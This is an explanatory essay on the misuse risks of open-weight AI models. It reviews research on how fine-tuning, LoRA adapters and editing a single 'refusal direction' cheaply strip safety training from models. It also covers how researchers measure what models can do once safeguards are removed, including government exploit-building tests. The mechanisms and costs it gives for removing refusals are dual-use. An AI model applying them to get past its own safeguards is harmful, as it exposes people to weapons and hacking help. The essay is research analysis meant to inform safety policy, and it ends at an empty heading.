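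This isn't a controlled experiment, because the two models have different base models and Z.ai put unusual effort into very long tasks. GLM-5.3's score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a difficult test of command-line work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3, proportionally more than on any of the security tests. The persistence behind that gain would also help with exploits. Nobody outside Z.ai can say how much of the improvement came from security practice and how much from general training. Moonshot's experiment suggests that general training could account for a large share, while the gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 suggests that security practice also accounted for a meaningful share.

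Z.ai had some warning, because Anthropic had publicly explained four months earlier that as models get better at programming, they also get better at hacking. Z.ai could have been surprised by how fast the improvement came, but it would be hard to argue that the improvement itself was unforeseeable.

### A protective measure in reverse

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders. Axios quotes the company's argument that an open world "must also have an open shield". There is no reason to doubt this aim, but a list of unfixed flaws in software is equally useful to someone who wants to attack it. An ability that a developer provides deliberately and with good intentions can therefore still be harmful.

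An experiment with drug-discovery software shows the same problem in a more extreme form. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Two of them worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose software proposes new molecules that might treat a disease. The software scores each proposal, and the search moves towards molecules with higher scores. It raises the score if it predicts that the molecule will have the desired medical effect and, as a safety measure, lowers the score if it predicts that the molecule will be poisonous.

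A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. In preparation, the researchers reversed the safety measure so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold they had set. Some were known chemical weapons that the researchers had not given the software as examples. They wrote that this possibility had never occurred to them before the invitation, despite years of work in the field.

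The researchers made none of the molecules. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and anyone with a promising design still has to obtain the ingredients and carry out difficult, dangerous chemistry. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how close anyone was to a weapon.

This case shows why good intentions in training offer limited protection. Software can avoid poisonous molecules only if it can identify them, and whoever controls the scoring can use that same ability to search for them. The company couldn't have removed the harmful ability without also losing the safety measure. Refusal training wouldn't have helped either, because the researchers changed what the software searched for, and it answered no requests that it could have been trained to refuse.

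The drug-discovery tool's ability to predict toxicity, which can be used for harm, came from specialised training on chemical data that was meant to protect patients. A general language model doesn't become equally good at predicting toxicity just by getting better at conversation or programming.

### What third parties add

Once a model's weights are public, people can train it further for purposes its developer never considered. In an early example from 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI, on millions of posts from a section of the forum 4chan notorious for racist and extremist content. Kilcher then let the model post there without disclosing what it was, and it imitated the forum's users well enough that many of the people who replied didn't realize they were arguing with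 a program.

Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, which restricted access and then disabled downloads. More than 300 technology experts signed a petition condemning the project.

GPT-J, which EleutherAI had not built for hate speech, provided the grammar and general knowledge. Kilcher's fine-tuning added the forum's style and a strong tendency to use it. The fine-tuning probably added less ability than the result suggests, because GPT-J was a base model without refusal training and people could probably have got abusive posts out of it already. Fine-tuning made the model reliable enough to produce them for days without supervision.

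Third parties can add abilities that an original image generator lacked. A general image model may have learned what a famous actor looks like from the thousands of photographs on the internet, but it can't accurately depict most people. Someone who wants fake pictures of a former classmate can train the model on photographs of that person. This usually produces a small add-on file that works with the original model and is easy to share.

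Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted these variants in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). They examined model descriptions on Hugging Face and Civitai, a website for sharing image models, and identified almost 35,000 variants that reproduce an identifiable person's likeness. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of more than 400 times each. Of these variants, 96% depicted women, who ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

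The count relies on descriptions, so it can't show what people did with the files after downloading them. Many descriptions signalled an intention to make sexual images, but some variants may have had other uses. The count also leaves out anything that people made and kept private, where most of the former classmates would probably be found.

In these variants, the uploader adds a face, and the original developer provides the ability to draw a realistic body in any pose and light. Most of the variants used Stable Diffusion or Flux, another open-weight model. A home computer was enough to make one, so adding the face took almost no computing power compared with training the original model.

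Cyber abilities have so far worked differently. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* records about 410,000 downloads in a month but lists only three fine-tuned versions, along with 37 compressed copies that need less memory. People don't have to declare what they make, so the real number is certainly higher, but the listed number is tiny compared with the 35,000 image variants. One reason is that a model with 753 billion parameters is expensive to train further, and improving it at exploitation the way Z.ai did takes many realistic practice environments. A would-be hacker also has less reason to train the model further, because it already has the ability when downloaded.

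Outsiders can also extend what a model can do without changing its weights. In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 said that its Tulongfeng system had matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Baptista and Chen report that 360 did this by combining AI models with security data and automated tools. If so, testing a model on its own may understate what a well-equipped user can do with it.

### Which harms need purpose-built training

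A model needs only general competence to do a harmful task when honest users want the same work done. Writing a fraudulent email takes the same skill as writing any other persuasive email, and finding a flaw to attack it takes nearly the same skill as finding it to repair it. Developers can make a model somewhat worse at the harmful version by leaving material out of its training, but they can't remove most of the ability without making the model worse at legitimate work. The purpose claim is therefore wrong about these harms, since a developer would have to deliberately *avoid* creating the ability.

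Purpose-built training matters more when a task depends on information that general training doesn't provide. The clearest example is a private person's face, and another is the specialised data needed to predict toxicity. Somebody has to collect this data and train a model on it. People who train models to make fake images usually intend the misuse, or at least make it very easy, whereas those who trained the drug-discovery software wanted safer medicines.

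GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits falls between these cases. General programming training would probably have produced much of it, and Z.ai's security exercises probably added more. A developer in this position can truthfully say that part of the ability was unavoidable, but it chose to add the rest.

As general models improve, they gain harmful abilities that outsiders once had to add through training. In 2022 Kilcher had to fine-tune a model to imitate 4chan. A current model could do it from a few sample posts if it didn't refuse. Newer image models can edit an ordinary photograph on request, without being trained on the person in it. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok turn photographs of real women into sexualised images. Nobody had to make a special variant of the model first, so whether Grok produced these images depended on its developer's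 safeguards.

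## How safety training is undone

Once a model has a harmful ability, refusals are the main safeguard inside the file that people download. Developers put a lot of work into them. Before releasing its Llama 2 Chat models in 2023, Meta had testers attack them to find weaknesses and trained them extensively on human ratings. Within months, researchers undid that training for less than $200. Others have since weakened refusals accidentally. Refusals are this easy to remove because refusal training changes how a model responds far more than what it knows, and much of the change is in the first few words of a reply.

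### Why refusals are shallow

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. The first words therefore influence all the later ones. A reply that starts with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, because such sentences usually continue that way in the model's training text.

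Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much refusals depend on their opening words. They sent 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama 2, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both base models had learned from ordinary text what tends to follow an apology, so they could continue a refusal without having been trained to refuse harmful requests.

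Refusal training can therefore succeed by making a few opening phrases more likely while barely changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Qi and colleagues found signs of this in both families. They compared the probabilities that the trained and base versions gave to each word of a harmful answer, and found that these differed most over the first few words and much less after that.

The way developers train refusals helps to explain this. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, so the examples never show a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this either, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the half-finished harmful answers that the training would need to penalise. If a reply gets past its first few words without a refusal, little in the training stops the model from continuing.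 When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

An invented example shows how changing the opening of a reply can change the whole answer. Suppose someone asks a model how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is on holiday, and the model can open its reply only with "I can't" or "First". It goes on to give usable instructions 1% of the time after "I can't" and 90% of the time after "First". Further training then changes only the odds of the two openings.

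| | "I can't" | "First" | Chance of usable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 2% | 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 2.8% |
| After further training | 20% | 80% | 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 72.2% |

The training changed the probabilities for the first word, and the next few hundred words followed from that. The model still contains the same information about burglary as before.

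A much smaller change can be enough if the software always picks the most probable token, as it often does in researchers' tests. If the probability of "I can't" then drops from 51% to 49%, every reply opens with "First" instead of a refusal, and the chance of usable instructions rises from 1% to 90%.

Real models have thousands of possible openings, and refusal training has some effect on later words, though how much depends on the method. One of several attempts at sturdier safeguards is training in stages, which in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) made the effect between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strong as the standard method did.

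Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that in open-weight reasoning models of moderate size, a refusal can be predicted fairly reliably from the model's internal state at the very start of its reasoning, even though the model could in principle arrive at a refusal later. Much larger models may differ.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

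Each fine-tuning example pairs a request with the reply the model should learn to give. For each token in that reply, the training software calculates the probability the model gave to that token coming next. The penalty for the token, called the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.001 gives about 6.9. The software then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss, so the largest corrections tend to come where the example differs most from what the model would have written.

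When a safety-trained model is fine-tuned on a harmful request with a compliant answer, its predictions differ most from the example at the start of the answer. The model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, but can predict much of the rest once the answer has begun. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that the probabilities changed most for the first few tokens. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of its weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

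Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, usually less than 1% of the model's size. This makes legitimate customisation affordable, and it lowers the cost of removing refusals just as much.

### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo that Gomes later cited, and reported them in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The figures below are the share of replies that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

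| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 with no openly harmful content, written to make the model more obedient | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. OpenAI was already screening customers' training data, but its screening didn't stop any of their experiments. Another set of ten examples, which had no harmful content, would have been especially hard to catch, since none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them.

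None of the 330 test requests appeared in the training data, yet the altered models complied with many kinds of requests that the examples hadn't covered, including requests for malware. In a policy brief about the experiments, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) conclude that the fine-tuning exposed harmful behaviours the model already had rather than adding new ones. The small number of examples supports this reading, because ten short conversations contain far too little information to teach a model how to write malware.

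Those experiments used a small version of Llama 2, but larger versions were no safer. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned all three sizes of the model on a single graphics chip for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). The largest, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two safety tests and performed about as well as before on two tests of general ability. Other teams got similar results around the same time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions one team that removed a model's safeguards with 100 malicious examples and another that needed 340 to do the same to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

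Closed models that companies offer for fine-tuning have had the same weakness, as the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 show. Providers have since added checks, but these haven't stopped every attack. Microsoft, for example, rejects training data in which it detects harmful content, and tests the finished model before the customer can use it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past four defences: data screening, added safety examples, a test of the finished model and filters on its output.

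OpenAI is withdrawing its self-service fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. The page gives no safety reason for this. The withdrawal will stop customers from altering OpenAI's models this way, but it won't make the models' refusals more robust.

### Twenty-one open-weight models

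The early experiments covered only a few models, and later studies used different tests, which made the results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same procedure. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Some were base models and others were post-trained. Five were versions of one Llama 3 model, each with defences that other researchers had added.

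The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one interfered with its internal state while it was running. For each model and method, software tried 40 variations to find the most harmful result. An automatic grader scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

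The team counted a result only if the altered model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search could have favoured models that agreed to everything but were no longer much use. When the search considered only harmfulness, one kind of fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

Even within the limit, at least one kind of tampering raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. This didn't require sophisticated methods, since plain fine-tuning on harmful examples produced an average score of 0.82 across the models, close to the 0.84 average for the most effective kind of tampering.

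The models differed much more before tampering than after it. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering, so its refusals were already weak. Llama models get substantial safety training, yet the highest scores after tampering were between 0.86 and 0.90 for all the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Meta's extra work on refusals matters when people use the model unaltered, but makes almost no difference to someone willing to alter it.

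Post-training had opposite effects in two of the model families. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful than their base versions. At 4 billion parameters, for example, harmfulness averaged 0.76 across the malicious methods for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model. The post-trained Llama models were more harmful than their base versions, especially at the smallest size. They refused about as often as the base models after tampering but gave better answers, because post-training had made them more capable assistants and tampering did not undo that.

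TAR, the best of the five defences, lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to about 18%. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, since the defence would hurt its users far more than its attackers.

In the University of Waterloo's press release about the results, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain concludes that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once anyone can modify it. The results support this conclusion better than they support the title, because the largest of the 21 models has 8 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading open-weight models.

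The team also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93. Both scores were higher than the same method achieved with the 8-billion-parameter models in their families, so size gave no protection in this range. Altering a model with trillions of parameters takes far more hardware, but these results give no reason to think its refusals would be more robust.

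### When nobody intends it

Training a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals. Alpaca and Dolly are popular collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. In the 2023 experiments, training on Alpaca raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8%, and training on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama 2 Chat's share rose from below 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly.

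In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated this on a larger scale with newer models. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets and produced 138 altered models. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The most compliant, a version of Mistral's small model Ministral-8B, complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning.

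The effect depended heavily on the type of data. When the team fine-tuned the seven main models with LoRA, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, typically by 22 points. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although the maths problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. In one example, the original Llama 3.1 refused to explain how to rob a bank. A copy trained on 1,600 Alpaca examples began a numbered plan, while a copy given the same amount of training on maths problems still refused.

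The importance of opening words may explain this difference. Alpaca's answers cover many kinds of request and are helpful from the first words, so training on them may make a model more likely to open helpfully whatever the request. Solutions to maths problems have a distinctive form, which may be less likely to carry over to other requests.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, and compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. When they kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones that one of the models had written, fine-tuning that model had a much smaller effect. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from what is new to the model in the data, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

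Researchers have proposed several other explanations. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) mentions that safety training may affect only small regions of a model's parameters, which other training can easily disturb. Models may also drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, because it involved so much more data. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has shown how much each contributes.

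Cao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning undoes safety training by making a model forget which requests are harmful. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *internal state* at that point. The researchers built simple detectors that used the original models' internal states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied these detectors unchanged to the altered models. At the end of the request, the detectors worked as well in all 138 altered models as in the originals, even in models that complied with most harmful requests.

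The difference appeared slightly later, at the last point before the reply begins. In the fine-tuned models with weakened refusals, the detectors typically missed 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The more a model's compliance had risen, the weaker the signal was at that point. The detectors can show that a model contains information about whether a request is harmful, but not that it uses that information. Still, the low miss rate at the end of the request suggests that the models had lost very little of it.

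Not every study finds that fine-tuning on harmless data makes models less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common early in training and less common later. The two largest models ended about as safe as they started. After training on school maths, one Qwen model's rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

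The same team also found that the safety measurements are less reliable than they appear. A Llama model trained on maths appeared safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Some models trained on multiple-choice tests learned to reply with a single letter, and did the same with harmful requests. The automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter gives little help with a harmful request.

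These findings conflict less with those of Cao and colleagues than they appear to. Four of the five datasets consisted of maths, science or reading questions with checkable answers, and Cao and colleagues also found that such tasks usually do little damage. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also mainly counted harmful content, while Cao and colleagues mainly measured compliance. Harmful content is rarer than compliance because a model can respond to a dangerous request with a safe answer. Harmless fine-tuning clearly can weaken refusals a great deal, but its effect in a particular case is hard to predict. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random starting point, compliance changed by up to 26 points.

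This matters for responsibility because it can happen without anyone intending it. Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that customises a model to be a better tutor in a school app, without realising that the training also removes the safeguards the original developer trained into it. Both the company and the developer could have foreseen the problem, since the research has been public since 2023, but only the company can test the finished app.

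### A single direction for refusal

Refusals can also be suppressed without further training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues discovered this while studying how refusals work inside 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024).

A model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in that space is like north-east on a map, where any two towns can be compared by how far north-east they are. Arditi and colleagues compared the internal states that harmful and harmless requests produce, and in each model they found a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused.

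When the researchers removed this one component from the models' internal state and left everything else in place, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga replied that it couldn't provide this information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Anyone who holds the weights can make the suppression permanent by editing them. This requires no examples of harmful answers, and the researchers estimate that the computing costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The edited Llama 2 models complied with 61% to 80%, but with only 4% to 23% when Meta's standard background instructions, which tell the model to be safe, were included. Whoever runs a downloaded model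 decides whether to include those instructions.

Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of unclear ones, and finds a different direction for each. Pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect, but removing one leaves other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. It also cites Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, as Cao and colleagues also found after harmless fine-tuning.

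These corrections don't make refusals look much sturdier, because the mechanism behind them still seems to occupy a small part of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues traced over 90% of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5% of a model's neurons, its simple processing units. Kazemi and colleagues found that a single neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards.

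Because the mechanism is narrow, removing refusals can also leave nearly everything else intact. Arditi and colleagues gave the original and edited models the same tests of general ability. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 percentage points on a broad knowledge test and by −0.7 to +1.5 points on school maths.

The only consistent loss was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover subjects such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and a good answer often involves declining to go along with the question, so some of the loss may come from removing the model's tendency to refuse. The researchers used several measures of a chat model's general quality because, they caution, every available one is flawed in some way.

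## What models can do once safeguards are removed

Because removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything new, the risk depends on how capable the original model is. Its refusals make that hard to measure, so researchers usually remove them and test the model again. OpenAI went further with one of its own models and trained it to be as dangerous as possible.

### Measuring what refusals hide

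*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, presents free software that removes refusals from an open-weight model and tests the model before and after. The paper defines a model's *effective dangerous capability* as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The *safety gap* is the difference in this capability between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

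The most direct test would put realistic dangerous requests to both versions and compare the replies with experts' answers. The team knew of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk in itself. It therefore measures two things separately and multiplies them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The toolkit measures accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. If a model does start to refuse, the toolkit counts the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The toolkit measures compliance on a separate set of 1,111 harmful questions, using an automatic grader to decide whether each reply complied.

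Suppose a model answers 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complies with 5% of the harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If someone then removes its refusals, and compliance rises to 95% while accuracy stays the same, its effective dangerous capability rises to 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The safety gap is the difference between the two values, 0.54, and is due entirely to the increase in compliance.

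Researchers removed the safeguards from five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology questions rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance with harmful requests was typically below 5% before removal and as high as 95% after it. If these compliance figures held for every model, multiplying accuracy by compliance would give the smallest model a score of 0.03 before removal and 0.52 after, and the largest 0.04 before and 0.81 after. The two models would look almost equally harmless at release and differ greatly only after someone removed the safeguards.

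With safeguards in place, every model scored below 0.05 except the 70-billion-parameter one, which complied more often from the start. Once the safeguards were removed, larger models scored higher. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. A developer who tests only the safeguarded version therefore learns little about how much a larger release adds to the risk. Yet the team found no public sign, as of July 2025, that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the refusals removed.

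A small safety gap may mean that a model knows little, but it may also mean that its refusals never worked. For example, a model with 60% accuracy that complies with 90% of harmful requests before its safeguards are removed and 95% afterward has a gap of only 0.03, because it was already dangerous at release.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so a model that answered at random would get about a quarter of them right. If it also complied with every request, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25. The usual correction for guessing subtracts 0.25 from the score and divides the result by 0.75. This lowers the smallest Llama model's score from 55% to 40% and the largest one's from 85% to 80%. The largest model's corrected score is twice the smallest's, so guessing can't explain why the gap grows with size.

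Multiplying the two scores also assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the measure is too high if models are less accurate on the harmful ones. Models seem likely to be less accurate on weapons questions, since detailed instructions are presumably rarer in training data than textbook biology.

Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than writing a good one. The team had the Llama models answer 100 harmless trivia questions in their own words. An automatic judge usually rated the answers from models whose refusals had been removed by fine-tuning 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals', although the loss was smaller in larger models. Models edited to suppress the refusal direction answered almost as well as the originals. The multiple-choice scores didn't reveal this difference, so they probably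 overstate how much some of the fine-tuned models could help an offender. They also can't show whether a person could carry out a model's instructions in a laboratory.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Someone who holds a model's weights can also train it to be better at causing harm. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported an attempt to find out how dangerous such training could make gpt-oss, which the company was about to release. Using a method it called *malicious fine-tuning*, OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

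For biology, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. These methods test more than the effect of removing refusals, because training can add skill and a web search can supply facts the model never learned.

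OpenAI found that the altered gpt-oss did worse than its own closed model o3, which it had rated below "High" in both fields on its internal scale of dangerous abilities. The altered model may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance over them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Comparing the altered model with o3 shows whether it had crossed a line that OpenAI considered dangerous, while comparing it with open-weight models assesses marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. If releases are judged by marginal risk, a long series of models, each only slightly better than the last, could all pass even if the final one was far more dangerous than the first.

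A worst-case estimate also depends on how much harmful capability the testers can draw out of the model. OpenAI's staff had more expertise and computing power than most criminals, so their estimate may be too high for an ordinary offender. But it could also be too low, because an attacker can keep working on a published model for years and combine it with tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. The result also supported releasing the model, which OpenAI wanted to do.

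The study's conclusion applied to gpt-oss in August 2025, and open-weight models have improved greatly since. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On hacking tasks, it matched a closed model released six months after the gpt-oss study. A developer who repeated OpenAI's study now would find it easier to show that a model adds little to what people can already download, but harder to show that a leading open-weight model is below the threshold for dangerous capabilities.

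### Government tests of newer open-weight models

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own servers, as an offender could. On 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, the model solved 39.3%, compared with 65.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI had outer safeguards such as filters switched off for the two closed models so that the test would measure what the models themselves could do.

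To combine results from several tests, CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise that chance to about 91%. CAISI uses these scores to match an open-weight model with the closed model nearest to it in ability.

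In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build an exploit, although each task could run to 300 messages. Those tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and an offender can also avoid stating one.

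GLM-5.2's compliance with exploit-building requests was therefore already close to 100% at release. By FAR.AI's formula, it had almost no safety gap for these requests, because there were hardly any refusals to remove. The model still refused some openly malicious requests, and those refusals could be removed. CAISI didn't test a version without refusals, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

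GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct, so the results cover only the compliance half of the formula.

Also in July 2026, a joint team from the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Within a fixed budget, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

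The average understates what a user who keeps trying could get from Kimi K3, because the model completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If every attempt has a one-in-ten chance, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. Failed attempts carry no risk in a simulation, but on a real network each one could alert the defenders.

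Several testers have used ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks start from known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. Their results for the same model agree fairly well, even though they used different set-ups.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Closed models in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | – | – | Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July | 24% | 32% | – | – |
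| Z.ai, August | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | Mythos 5 78.0% |
| CAISI, September (best of three attempts) | – | – | about 61% | – |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | 21.0% | – | 52.1% | Opus 4.8 32.6% |

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The records showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that controlled the model's reasoning and whether it could see its earlier reasoning, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

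The institute couldn't tell how much each setting had contributed. It concluded that a model may have an ability that a test fails to find, because attackers can change the tools, the information and the way they ask. This applies to every low score in the table, including Kimi K3's.

With the new settings, GLM-5.3 reached the most severe tier in eight tasks. In seven of these it achieved *arbitrary code execution*, making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses. The institute estimated the cost at about $17 a task. Kimi K3 had never achieved arbitrary code execution in July, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. GLM-5.3's results undermined that argument, at least for building exploits.

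### Anthropic and Irregular on GLM-5.3

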